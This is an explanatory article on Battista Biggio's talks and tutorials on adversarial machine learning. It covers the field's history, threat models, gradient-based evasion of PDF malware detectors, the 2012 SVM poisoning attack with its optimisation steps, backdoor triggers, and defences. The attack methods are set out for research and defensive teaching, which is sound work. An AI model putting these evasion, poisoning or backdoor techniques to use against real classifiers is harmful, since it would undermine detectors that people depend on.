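# Battista Biggio's tutorials, keynotes and talks on adversarial machine learning

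## Who Biggio is, what the talks are, and when the field began

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems whose input or training data an opponent manipulates. For example, a spammer might reword a message to get past a filter, or someone might slip bad examples into the filter's training data. Battista Biggio, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Cagliari in Italy, has worked on these attacks since around 2010. Since at least 2017 he has also taught them in public, to audiences ranging from security researchers to TEDx attendees.

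Biggio has spent nearly all of that career at Cagliari. Biggio's personal page, *Battista Biggio*, lists three degrees there, the last a PhD in 2010, then a long postdoctoral post with a visiting stay in Tübingen, a tenure-track job from 2017 and a full professorship from 2024. The early research covered spam filtering, malware detection, web security and biometric recognition, all tasks where someone is already trying to get past the system. Fabio Roli, Biggio's partner in the tutorial on which most of the talks are based, founded Cagliari's Pattern Recognition and Applications laboratory in 1995, according to *Fabio Roli*, a speaker page of the International Association for Pattern Recognition. Roli now directs sAIferLab, a joint laboratory on the safety and security of AI, and Biggio is a research co-director there.

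Biggio also has a commercial interest in the subject. In 2015 he co-founded Pluribus One, a cybersecurity company, and he still manages its research and development. In 2022 he joined the advisory council of Bosch AI Shield, an AI security business. Pluribus One benefits when organisations take attacks on machine learning seriously. Its website hosts the tutorial's page, and the tutorial's companion article lists it as an affiliation alongside the university. These ties are a reason to check Biggio's claims about who came first against outside accounts, though they don't make any technical result wrong.

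### The basic terms, in one spam filter

A classifier is a program that uses rules learned from examples to assign inputs to classes. In *Wild Patterns*, the slides for a keynote at the security conference RAID, Biggio (2025) explains how to fool a classifier, using an example email short enough to score by hand.

The filter in the example checks for a fixed list of words. Each word is a feature, with the value 1 if it appears in the email and 0 if it does not. The filter has learned a weight for each word from emails that people have labelled: +2 for "start", +1 each for "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year", −3 for "university" and −4 for "campus". It adds up the weights of the words it finds and marks the email as spam if the total is above zero. An email promising to "Start 2007 with a bang!" contains all five words with positive weights and scores 6, so the filter stops it. The spammer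 then writes "St4rt" and "b4ng", which people can still read but the filter does not recognise, and adds "campus" at the end. The total is now 3 − 4 = −1, and the email gets through.

That is an evasion attack. The attacker changes the input at test time, when the filter is already in use, without altering the filter itself. A poisoning attack tampers with the examples the filter learns from. Suppose the spammer sends junk stuffed with words like "campus", and the filter later trains on it. The filter stops counting "campus" as a sign of honest mail and may begin to block real messages from universities. Nelson and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind on a spam filter before 2010. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot trace both weaknesses to designers' traditional assumption that the environment is benign, during training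 and afterwards.

Two more terms, "support vector machine" and "gradient", come up in every talk. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. In its simplest form it draws a straight boundary and has one weight per feature, like the filter above. With a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are, the boundary can curve. No word then has a fixed weight, because the effect of adding "campus" depends on what else is in the email. For a given input, the gradient is the direction in which the score changes fastest. Engineers use gradients during training to adjust a model until its errors shrink. An attacker can keep the model fixed and use the gradient to adjust the input instead. For the simple filter, the gradient with respect to the input is the list of weights, which is the same for every email. This matters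 for the question of who used gradients first.

### The talks

Biggio's own list, *Talks*, runs from 2017 to 2023. The table below combines it with conference pages and slides, and adds the later appearances.

| Date | Occasion | Title or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ICCV, a computer vision conference | Tutorial with Roli, "Adversarial Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning" |
| 2018 | IJCAI-ECAI, EUSIPCO, ECCV and ACM CCS (AI, signal processing, vision, security) | Further editions of the tutorial |
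| 14 September 2018 | IBM's Nemesis workshop, Dublin | Invited talk |
| 15–16 November 2018 | Winter school at ICTP, Trieste | "Wild Patterns: Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning" |
| 2019 | ICMLC, a machine learning conference | Further edition of the tutorial |
| 25 October 2019 | Avast's CyberSec & AI conference, Prague | "Machine Learning Security: Adversarial Attacks and Defenses" |
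| 10 June 2020 | CASA Distinguished Lecture Series | "Wild Patterns: Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning" |
| 20 May 2021 | AI for Good seminar series | "Trustworthy AI: Poisoning Attacks on AI" |
| 19 July 2022 | ICML, a machine learning conference: Test of Time Award | "Poisoning Attacks against SVMs: Ten Years After" |
| 2022 | Workshop at ICML | "Machine Learning Security: Lessons Learned and Future Challenges" |
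| 5 October 2022 | Security conference of ETSI, a European standards body | "AI Security: Lessons Learned and Recent Advances" |
| 24 November 2023 | TEDx ViaTirso | "Hacking AI: Towards Intelligent Machines that Humans Can Trust" |
| 20 October 2025 | RAID, Gold Coast, Australia | "Wild Patterns: Twenty Years of Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning Security" |
| 1 September 2026 | BOOST summer school, Bologna | "Wild Patterns: A Twenty-Year Arms Race between Attacks and Defenses in AI" |

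Some of the rows here are versions of the same talk. Biggio's Trieste slides, titled *Wild Patterns*, come from the tutorial with Roli, according to a note on the slides. Roli had already given a half-day tutorial called "Adversarial Pattern Recognition" in 2016. Biggio and Roli use "wild patterns" to mean inputs crafted to subvert a classifier.

The Bologna lectures are the only 2026 appearance with a published date and abstract. *BOOST Summer School 2026, second part* (2026) lists two one-hour slots for Biggio in a timetable still marked tentative. ELICSIR, an Italian foundation, runs the school for undergraduates and first-year master's students. The abstract describes two decades of attack and defence and says that "So far, nobody has won." It also says that researchers lack rigorous, scalable ways to test models under attack, a criticism Biggio had made in very similar words in *Machine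 Learning Security*, the abstract of the 2022 ICML workshop talk. The newer abstract ends by suggesting that trustworthy AI may have to come from a larger system with several layers of defence, since a single unbreakable model may never exist.

### Did the field start in 2014?

Biggio makes one historical claim throughout his teaching, and it is the title of a slide in his 2025 keynote: "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!" That year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues presented a paper at the ICLR conference showing that tiny changes to a photograph could make a deep neural network, a model with many layers of learned features, misclassify it. They called such inputs adversarial examples, a name still used today. In the keynote's illustration, the network mistakes a school bus for an ostrich with 97% confidence.

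In *Wild Patterns*, the tutorial's companion article, Biggio and Roli (2017) called the 2014 start date the "primary misconception" about the field. They cited eleven papers that "implicitly" accept it. They were objecting to a habit of citation. Nobody on their list had set out to argue that the subject was new in 2014, and the dates are easy to check.

The timeline begins with work on spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and in 2005 Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Dalvi and colleagues also proposed preparing a classifier for attacks by retraining it repeatedly on simulated ones. From 2006 to 2010 Barreno, Nelson, Rubinstein, Joseph and Tygar developed a taxonomy that separated training-time attacks from test-time attacks, and tried several of them. Rubinstein and colleagues, for example, corrupted a detector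 of abnormal network traffic by feeding it useless traffic during training. By then the subject had a 2007 workshop at the NIPS conference, a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, and a yearly workshop called AISec, which reached its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio's two papers with colleagues at Cagliari and elsewhere followed, on poisoning SVMs in 2012 and on evasion in 2013.

Biggio is right that the field existed before 2014, with a vocabulary and a community. Credit is harder to assign, because being "first" could refer to at least three different achievements.

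Biggio and Roli credit the first attacks on classifiers, "to the best of our knowledge", to Dalvi and colleagues, who were not part of the Cagliari group. They also mention older work in which Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material. That work counts as an earlier attack on a classifier only if presenting a forged object to a sensor is an attack on the learning system behind it.

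**The first gradient-based attacks.** Here Biggio does claim to have been first. His list of talks describes the 2012 poisoning paper as the "first paper proposing gradient-based attacks against machine learning", with the 2013 evasion paper as its sequel. The best evidence that the idea was new is a mistake two specialists made shortly before the evasion paper. Early in 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack succeeded half the time against a linear classifier, but on only 0.025% of the malicious files against a nonlinear SVM. They concluded that the nonlinearity itself gave protection, since an attacker would find it hard to invert. As Biggio and Roli tell it, the Cagliari group read this and asked what would happen if the attack were designed for nonlinear classifiers. The 2013 paper, co-written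 with Šrndić and Laskov, used the gradient to decide how to change each file, and evaded nonlinear SVMs and neural networks. A year later Šrndić and Laskov used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Laskov had also co-written the 2012 poisoning paper, so he already knew about gradient attacks on training data. That he still believed in early 2013 that nonlinearity gave protection suggests gradient-based evasion was not common knowledge. But neither he nor Šrndić is an independent witness on who was first, since both share the credit for the attack.

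The claim needs one qualification. The spammers' method of 2004 and 2005 changed the words with the largest weights first. In a linear filter the weights are the gradient, so those attacks followed the gradient without computing it or calling it that. The 2013 paper added a way to follow the gradient when it differs from one input to the next. Biggio's personal page makes a broader claim, that the team was the first "to formalize attacks on ML models as optimization problems". This is harder to defend, because the keynote's timeline lists the work of 2004 and 2005 as "minimum-distance evasion of linear classifiers", and looking for the smallest change that fools a classifier is already an optimisation problem.

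Szegedy and colleagues were the first to demonstrate adversarial examples on deep image networks. The Cagliari group had also attacked an image classifier, in 2013, but it was a simple SVM that told handwritten 3s from 7s by the grey levels of 784 pixels. The neural network whose gradient the keynote derives has a single hidden layer. Szegedy and colleagues worked on large networks that recognised objects in photographs, and they were studying what the networks had learned, not their security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. They expected to have to change the background or the object's shape visibly, but the changes they found were almost invisible, which surprised them and later many others. Biggio and Roli give this account themselves, and cite a talk by Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, that also describes the two groups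 as starting from different premises.

Biggio calls the 2014 result an independent rediscovery that came "one year later". "Independent" seems fair. The one-year gap arises because Biggio and Roli's timeline dates work by its peer-reviewed publication. Szegedy and colleagues released their paper in 2013, the date given in *From Evasion to Jailbreak*, the tutorial slides of Biggio's Cagliari colleagues Brau and Mura (2026). By release date, both results are from the same year. "Rediscovery" fits the use of gradients, but it fits badly with the finding that the best image recognisers of the day would fail on changes people could hardly see, which nobody had shown before.

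Biggio and Roli also argue that deep learning researchers later repeated other old results. Their main example is the surrogate model, a copy that the attacker trains to stand in for a target whose details are unknown. In 2017 Papernot and colleagues used one to break a well-known defence called distillation, and Biggio and Roli trace the idea to their own 2013 paper. The two attacks are similar, but by Biggio and Roli's own description, the attacker in the 2013 experiment still knew a good deal about the target, because the surrogate was the same kind of algorithm trained on different data.

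Outside accounts give limited help here. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) credit Dalvi, Lowd and Meek with the first attacks, Biggio and colleagues with turning the subject into a discipline with a structured threat model, and Szegedy and colleagues with the first demonstration on deep networks. They do not name a first gradient-based attack. The survey is also weak evidence because its introduction closely follows Biggio and Roli's, with the same fake fingerprints, the same 2007 workshop and the same complaint about a "misconception" over 2014. It shows that the Cagliari version of the history has spread, but not that anyone else has checked it. Speaker biographies at the ICML workshop and the Bologna school also repeat the gradient claim, in wording close to Biggio's own page. The poisoning paper's 2022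 Test of Time Award did come from outside, from the conference that had published the paper ten years earlier.

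## The "Wild Patterns" tutorial: designing classifiers that expect an attacker

The history takes up only a small part of the tutorial. Biggio and Roli designed the half-day version to introduce security specialists to adversarial machine learning and show them how to build classifiers that someone will try to defeat. Biggio's 2018 Trieste slides go through that design process in order, starting with why ordinary classifiers fail.

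### Two assumptions that fail under attack

Standard machine learning assumes that the source of the data does not react to the classifier, and that any noise in the data is random. A bank's cheque reader, for example, reads handwriting from people who are not trying to confuse it, and the noise comes from accidents such as smudges on the paper. If both assumptions hold, new inputs will resemble the training examples, and a classifier that did well in testing should do well in use.

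Spam breaks both assumptions. Biggio and Roli use a simple version of the open-source filter SpamAssassin that gives "buy" a weight of 1.0 and "viagra" 5.0, and blocks any message that scores above 5.0. "Buy Viagra!" scores 6.0, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "conference" (−2.0) and "meeting" (−3.0), which lowers the score to 1.0 and gets the message through. The source of the data has reacted to the classifier, and the "noise" is two words the spammer chose because they lower the score.

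Biggio and Roli point out that communication theory has long had two views of noise. Claude Shannon treated a noisy channel as a source of random errors, so many errors at once are unlikely. Richard Hamming treated it as an opponent who can corrupt any symbols, up to a fixed number. Researchers in adversarial machine learning take Hamming's view and look for the worst change an opponent could make within some limit.

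The tutorial's main story is about image spam. Around 2004, spammers began putting their text inside images, which filters did not read. The Cagliari laboratory wrote a SpamAssassin plug-in that extracted the text with character recognition software, and it worked for a while. Spammers then distorted the images, much as websites distort the letters in a CAPTCHA, so that people could read the text but the software could not. The laboratory responded with another plug-in that looked for signs of the distortion.

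Biggio and Roli call this pattern reactive, because the defender learns about each trick only after spammers have used it. They want designers to simulate attacks before release, measure the damage, add defences where needed, and repeat the process. They sum up the approach in three "golden rules": know your adversary, be proactive, and protect your classifier.

### Know your adversary: the threat model

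To know the adversary, a designer writes a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker may aim to violate integrity, availability or privacy. A spammer who gets one message past a working filter violates its integrity. Someone who makes the filter block so much real mail that people switch it off violates its availability. A privacy attack extracts information about the model or the people in its data.

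An attacker's knowledge can range from everything about the system (a white-box attack) to little beyond its answers (a black-box attack). Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge at all. Someone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and also has to learn what kind of features it uses, because adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that watches programs as they run. Biggio and Roli also apply Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule from cryptography that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Designers should therefore test the white-box case too, since it gives an estimate of the worst damage.

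Capability covers which data the attacker can change, and how much. An altered spam message must still make sense to its reader, and altered malware must still run. A test against an attacker without such limits would be a poor guide to how the classifier performs against real ones. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring performance at several levels of knowledge and capability and plotting the results as a curve, because a single accuracy figure would not show how quickly a classifier fails as the attacker gets stronger.

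Biggio combines the goal with the data under attack in a table that he has updated over the years. The dates below mark entries that were not in the 2018 version.

| Data the attacker changes | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion (adversarial examples) | Sponge attacks (by 2022) | Model extraction, model inversion, membership inference |
| Training data | Backdoors and other targeted poisoning | Indiscriminate poisoning; sponge poisoning (by 2022) | Poisoning that makes privacy leaks easier later (by 2025) |

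Biggio explains in a course lecture that sponge attacks make a neural network use more energy, which matters most on small devices. In the privacy column, model extraction copies a model by querying it, model inversion reconstructs sensitive data such as a user's face, and membership inference works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Two of the table's cells were empty in 2018, and researchers later found attacks that fit them. Sponge attacks had filled one by the time Biggio spoke at ETSI in 2022, and in his 2025 keynote he filled the other with poisoning that helps an attacker extract private data later.

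Official guidance now has a similar structure. On 9 November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026). It classifies attacks by type of learning method, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's previous edition already used goals, capabilities and knowledge, but the emphasis has changed. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the new draft as focused on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions. The draft adds a separate index of attacks on these systems, whereas Biggio's table has no category for them.

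Biggio and Roli built their framework on the earlier taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, and NIST may have drawn on it too, so the similarity does not show that NIST took its scheme from Cagliari. Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the NIST draft, also wrote a 2018 paper on poisoning with Biggio, but that does not establish where the scheme came from. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

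### Be proactive: evasion as an optimisation problem

A proactive designer carries out the best available attack before an opponent does. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned the search for that attack into a mathematical problem. Suppose a classifier gives each input x a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker looks for a change d that solves:

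minimise g(x + d), subject to size(d) ≤ limit

The limit is how much the attacker can change an input, such as the number of words a spammer can add before the message stops making sense. The attacker aims for the lowest score available rather than one just below zero, because the defender could catch borderline cases by moving the threshold slightly. A low score also leaves a margin for error when the attacker knows the classifier only roughly.

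Gradient descent gives an approximate solution. The attacker computes the gradient of g at the current input and takes a small step in the opposite direction, which lowers the score. If the total change exceeds the limit, the attacker moves back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker repeats these steps until the score stops falling. Where features are whole numbers, such as word counts, the attacker picks the permitted change that best matches the gradient's direction.

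This answered a puzzle from early 2013, when Šrndić and Laskov thought that a nonlinear SVM resisted their attack because it was hard to invert. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the SVM's score at the current point, which is easy to calculate, so the SVM doesn't have to be inverted. The score is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to training examples. Following the gradient downhill moves the input away from malicious examples and towards legitimate ones, and distant examples have almost no effect.

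Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 500 malicious PDF files from the Contagio collection and 500 harmless ones from the web. They averaged the results over five random splits of the files into equal training and test sets. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF can break it, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a limit of 50. The team set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files (Biggio's later slides give 1%).

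With full knowledge, the attacker evaded the linear SVM almost every time after adding 5 to 10 keywords. In most cases the attack repeated one keyword, "/Linearized", which had the largest weight. The nonlinear SVM was harder to evade, and the neural network was harder still. The network's score hardly changed across large regions, so the gradient there was close to zero and the attack stalled. The team then added a "mimicry" term that pulled the input towards known legitimate files. This slowed attacks on the linear SVM, but it made the nonlinear SVM easier to evade and let the attack make progress against the neural network.

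The attacker with limited knowledge collected 100 files, labelled them with the target's outputs, and trained a surrogate of the same type on the same features. Attacks built on the surrogate worked on the target only slightly less often. Biggio and Roli explain that different classifiers tend to rely on the same features, so an input that fools one often fools another. The conditions favoured the attacker, though, because the 100 files came from the same collection as the target's data.

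The experiment overturned the claim that nonlinearity makes a detector safe, although the nonlinear models were harder to evade. Its results cannot be compared directly with the 0.025% that Šrndić and Laskov reported, because Biggio and colleagues tested a different set of features and plotted evasion rates as curves without giving a single figure. They also changed keyword counts instead of editing real files, arguing that it would be straightforward to edit a file to match.

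### Protect your classifier: robust optimisation

If small changes to the input can cause large changes in the score, one defence is to make the score less sensitive. In robust optimisation, also called adversarial training, the designer finds the worst permitted change to each training example and adjusts the model to classify the altered examples correctly:

minimise over models the sum of [ maximum over permitted d of loss(x + d) ]

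The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. Training now includes the attacker's search, so it can become slow. Biggio and Roli cite a 2009 result by Xu and colleagues that gives a shortcut for linear models. When the score and the loss are both linear, training against the worst change is the same as ordinary training plus a penalty on the model's weights. Engineers already use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

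The right penalty on a classifier's weights depends on how the attacker can change the input. If a spammer can change only a few words, the designer should make the largest weight as small as possible, because it limits how far each change can shift the score. In the "Buy Viagra!" message, a single misspelling of "viagra" removes 5.0 of the 6.0 points. A filter that spread the same evidence over many words would force the spammer to change many of them. If the attacker can instead change every feature slightly, as with the pixels of an image, the small effects add up, so the designer should penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values.

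Demontis, Biggio and colleagues applied this to Drebin, a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps on the phone itself. They used 5,600 malicious and 121,000 harmless apps, training on 30,000, testing on 60,000 and averaging the results over ten runs. Their version, Sec-SVM, penalises the largest weight so that no single feature decides the outcome and an attacker has to alter more of an app to hide it. Biggio and Roli call this penalty optimal against attacks that change few features, so the protection depends on how well the designer has predicted the attack. Even if the prediction is right, evasion is harder but still possible.

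For deep networks the equivalence is only approximate, and designers usually generate attacks during training. In the course lecture *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples* (Biggio, 2022), an undefended network classifies 0.3% of inputs correctly under attack. Adversarial training raises this robust accuracy to 44.7%, so the network still misclassifies more than half of the inputs under attack.

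The other defence in the tutorial is to reject unfamiliar inputs. Many classifiers label anything far from their training data as legitimate, which leaves "blind spots" that attackers can exploit. Drawing a tighter boundary around the legitimate examples forces the attacker to imitate them, which may be hard when a file must contain working malicious code. It also causes more false alarms on unusual but harmless inputs. Biggio and Roli warn that rejection is not enough against deep networks, citing Sabour and colleagues, who altered images so that a network represented them internally much as it would a different image. Other defences from those years looked stronger than they were because their designers had tested them badly.

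### Are adversarial examples a real threat?

Biggio and Roli asked their audience this question near the end of the tutorial. In the school bus example, the attacker sets the exact value of every pixel, but someone attacking a car's camera can only change what is in front of it and has no control over distance, angle or light.

Biggio and Roli presented evidence for and against the claim that adversarial examples work in the physical world. Kurakin and colleagues photographed adversarial images with a phone and found that a network still misclassified a significant fraction of them. Sharif and colleagues made patterned glasses that led a face recognition system to identify a 41-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich. But when Lu and colleagues (2017) photographed an altered image from different distances and angles, a network classified most of the photographs correctly. They concluded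 that a car would misread an altered stop sign only from a small range of distances. Athalye and colleagues then showed how to overcome this by choosing a change that works on average over many simulated views of an object. Biggio and Roli concluded that adversarial objects are possible, but that nobody had yet tested them at scale in realistic conditions.

They also discuss an objection from Gilmer and colleagues (2018), who questioned why so much research looks for changes that people cannot see. Gilmer and colleagues were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability", and asked when an attacker would do better to use an adversarial example than to attack another part of the system. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly argues that it is unclear how the usual threat model applies to deployed systems and that attackers have other options.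 Biggio and Roli accept much of the objection, noting that a small change may go unnoticed for longer but that many security applications do not require one. The objection therefore applies mainly to research on images. Someone who opens a malicious PDF does not count its keywords, for example, and the 2013 attack limited how many could be added without requiring the additions to be invisible.

A later objection applies to Biggio's method. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argued that researchers and practitioners had grown apart. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains that gradient attacks are impractical in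 network intrusion detection because outsiders can't see the model's gradients, the systems are not built to answer their queries, and network features constrain one another. Simple changes made blindly are more practical than gradient attacks, and most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit.

The attack in *PDF-Malware* (2021) added empty objects to malicious PDFs until they had about as many as a normal file. This simple change fooled a neural network trained on Contagio data more than 98% of the time, without using gradients. The result supports the critics' view of how attackers behave, but also Biggio's warning that such classifiers are fragile.

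The best reply is that a gradient attack measures how weak a classifier is, whether or not criminals would use the same method. Šrndić and Laskov misjudged the nonlinear SVM because they tested it with a weaker attack. An attacker without gradients can also find the same weaknesses by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection this way, by modelling an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, instead of using gradients to calculate which changes to try. In the 2025 keynote, Biggio describes his group's algorithm for inserting pieces of harmless programs into Windows malware, which uses only the detector's responses to improve the result. The modified malware evaded some commercial antivirus products on VirusTotal, which scans files with many such products.

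This reply justifies using gradient attacks as a test, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on defending against them. To decide that, a company with a limited budget needs to know which attacks are likely, as well as what an attacker could do in the worst case. Apruzzese and colleagues have the better evidence on which attacks are likely, at least for network intrusion, where simple evasion is the more pressing problem.

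## The ICML 2022 Test of Time talk: ten years of research on poisoned training data

Poisoning, unlike evasion, changes the model. On 19 July 2022 Biggio gave a plenary talk, "Poisoning Attacks against SVMs: Ten Years After", at the machine learning conference ICML. The conference had just given its Test of Time Award to the poisoning paper he wrote with Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov in 2012.

The Test of Time award goes to a paper from ten years earlier that has had significant impact. The University of Liechtenstein, Laskov's employer at the time of the award, says the paper ranked first of the 244 presented at ICML 2012. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee called it "one of the earliest and most impactful papers" on poisoning and credited it with starting a thorough investigation of the problem. "One of the earliest" is accurate, since Rubinstein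 and others had already poisoned simpler systems.

According to AIhub's report on the talk, Biggio explained that work on poisoning from about 2006 to 2010 dealt with simple models in security tasks such as spam filtering. Biggio and his two co-authors, who were working together in Tübingen in 2011, wanted to know whether a more complex classifier, closer to the state of the art, would fail too. They chose the SVM because it was popular and had a solid theory behind it. Biggio then discussed later work, including adversarial examples for deep networks and other types of attack.

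### How the 2012 attack works

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, consider an attacker who can add one example to the training data. Suppose the classifier tells handwritten 0s from 4s. The attacker fixes the new example's label, say "0", and looks for the image that will do the most harm under that label. To measure the harm, the attacker collects a separate set of clean examples, called a validation set, and checks how badly the classifier does on it after training on the poisoned data:

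maximise over x the loss of model w on the clean validation data,
where w is the model that minimises the training loss on the original data plus x

This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker searches for the poison example x, and for every x the victim trains a new model w. The validation loss is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example that the SVM classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, and grows as the example moves towards the boundary and past it. Counting errors directly would not work, because the count changes in jumps and the attacker would have no gradient to follow.

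The gradient is easy to calculate in evasion because the model stays fixed, but in poisoning the model changes whenever x changes. Finding the direction of a single step by changing each pixel slightly and retraining would take 784 retrainings for a 784-pixel image. Biggio and colleagues avoided the retraining by using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that every fully trained SVM satisfies.

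Training gives each example a weight, α. Examples well on the correct side of the boundary get a weight of zero and have no influence on it. Examples inside the margin or on the wrong side get the maximum weight. Examples exactly on the margin's edge usually get something in between, and for these the KKT conditions require the label (+1 or −1) times the score to equal 1. The weights of the two classes must also balance. If x moves by a tiny amount and no example changes group, these equalities still hold, so the changes on each side must cancel out:

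for each example i on the edge: Σ Q(i,j) dα(j) + α(x) dQ(i,x) + y(i) db = 0
and for all of them together: Σ y(j) dα(j) = 0

Q(i,j) is the similarity of examples i and j, with a minus sign if their labels differ. The sums run over the examples on the edge, y is a label, and b is the boundary's offset. The term with dQ(i,x) is the disturbance from moving the poison example, and the other terms are the changes in the trained SVM that compensate for it. With m examples on the edge, there are m + 1 equations and m + 1 unknowns. The attacker can solve them to find how the retrained SVM would differ, without retraining it, and then use ordinary calculus to get the gradient of the validation loss.

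The whole attack then goes as follows:

1. Copy an example from the class under attack, such as a 4, and label it 0.
2. Train the SVM with this example included.
3. Compute the gradient and move the example a small step in the direction that raises the validation loss.
4. Update the SVM for the new position, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops rising.

The steps have to be tiny because the equations hold only while no example changes group. The starting point also matters, because if the poison example's weight falls to zero, moving it further has no effect and the search stalls.

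The gradient depends on the data only through similarities between data points, so the attack also works on SVMs with kernels, whose boundaries can curve. The attack produces an actual input, whereas earlier attacks on nonlinear models found a harmful point in the kernel's internal feature space, where an attacker has no practical way to work directly.

### One bad image in a hundred

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a linear SVM and three pairs of digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 features. They trained on 100 images, used 500 for validation and measured the final error on about 2,000 test images.

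In the runs shown, a single poison image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The initial 2–5% already includes the effect of one mislabelled image, because the search starts from one. The increase therefore comes from the calculated changes to the image, and a random labelling mistake would have done much less damage. The changes are visible in the images, where the bottom of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the lower part of the 9 became rounder, like an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise, like a 0.

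They then added more poison images, one after another, up to about 8% of the training data, and averaged the results over several random draws. The error grew steadily with the share of poison, but it varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small data sets. They published these results only as curves.

The small training set also limits how far the single-image result generalizes. One image among 100 is about 1% of the data, which in a million-image collection would be 10,000 images. The experiment showed that an SVM trained on very little data is fragile, but not that one example can significantly affect a large model.

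Biggio and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, which they call "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They justify it as a worst case and suggest that a real attacker could use similar data instead. The search may also stop at a local peak in the error when there is a higher one elsewhere. It did reach good peaks on artificial data with two features, where they could compute the whole error surface. They optimised multiple poison points one at a time, although optimising them together might do more harm.

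They considered control of the labels an important practical limitation. A spammer can send any message, but the recipient decides whether to mark it as spam. Some attacks avoid this problem, such as the junk mail stuffed with words like "campus". *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024), a review that Biggio co-wrote, describes a commercial version in which a company puts a competitor's name in spam to get the competitor's real emails blocked. The attack needs no false labels because recipients correctly mark the messages as spam. However, it exploits a simple link between words and classes, which the more general 2012 method does not assume.

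### Neural networks and backdoors

The KKT method needs a model whose training ends at a precisely defined optimum. Biggio's group applied it to several other models of this kind, including logistic regression, but neural networks were harder to attack this way. In the Trieste slides, Biggio notes that Koh and Liang, who won ICML's best paper award in 2017, attacked a deep network by freezing all but its last layer. That year Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues introduced back-gradient optimisation, which doesn't need the KKT conditions. It works backwards through the training steps to calculate how the poison example affected the final model.

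That made it possible to attack neural networks trained from start to finish, but the attacks required a lot of computation. In their 2024 review, Cinà and colleagues still listed the computation needed for optimised attacks on large models among the field's open problems. A method by Feng and colleagues needs less computation and makes the poison look correctly labelled, but it assumes that the attacker controls the entire training set.

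A backdoor attack can work without this calculation. In 2017, Gu and colleagues put a yellow sticker on some images of stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. A classifier trained on this data still recognised ordinary stop signs, but mistook those with the sticker, called the trigger, for speed limit signs. The attacker needs almost no knowledge of the model, but must be able to add examples during training and show the trigger later.

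*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), another review Biggio co-wrote, calls the 2012 type of attack indiscriminate poisoning because it raises the error on inputs in general. The review explains that this attack fails in a common setting, where a company pays someone else to train a model. The company will normally check the model's accuracy on its own data before using it, and would reject one that makes many errors. A backdoored model passes this check because the company's test images do not contain the trigger.

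Researchers have also made backdoors harder to see. Some triggers blend a faint pattern into the whole image, and others are natural-looking objects, such as sunglasses on a face. Doan and colleagues gave every image its own invisible trigger, but this again required the computationally intensive optimisation that was unnecessary with the sticker.

Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on one chosen input, without a trigger. In an attack by Shafahi and colleagues, the attacker alters a picture of a parrot so that a network represents it internally much like a chosen picture of a dog. The altered picture still looks like a parrot and has the right label, but a model trained on it classifies the dog picture as a parrot. The attack works only if the victim reuses the network's earlier layers without retraining them.

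### Defences and what remains unsolved

A poison example usually has to differ from other examples with its label to shift a boundary far, so many defences look for outliers. In 2018 Jagielski, Biggio and colleagues developed one called TRIM for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. TRIM fits a model, keeps the examples whose predictions are closest to their recorded values, and fits the model again to those, repeating this until the selection stops changing. On a data set of loans, the model's mean squared error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained without poison.

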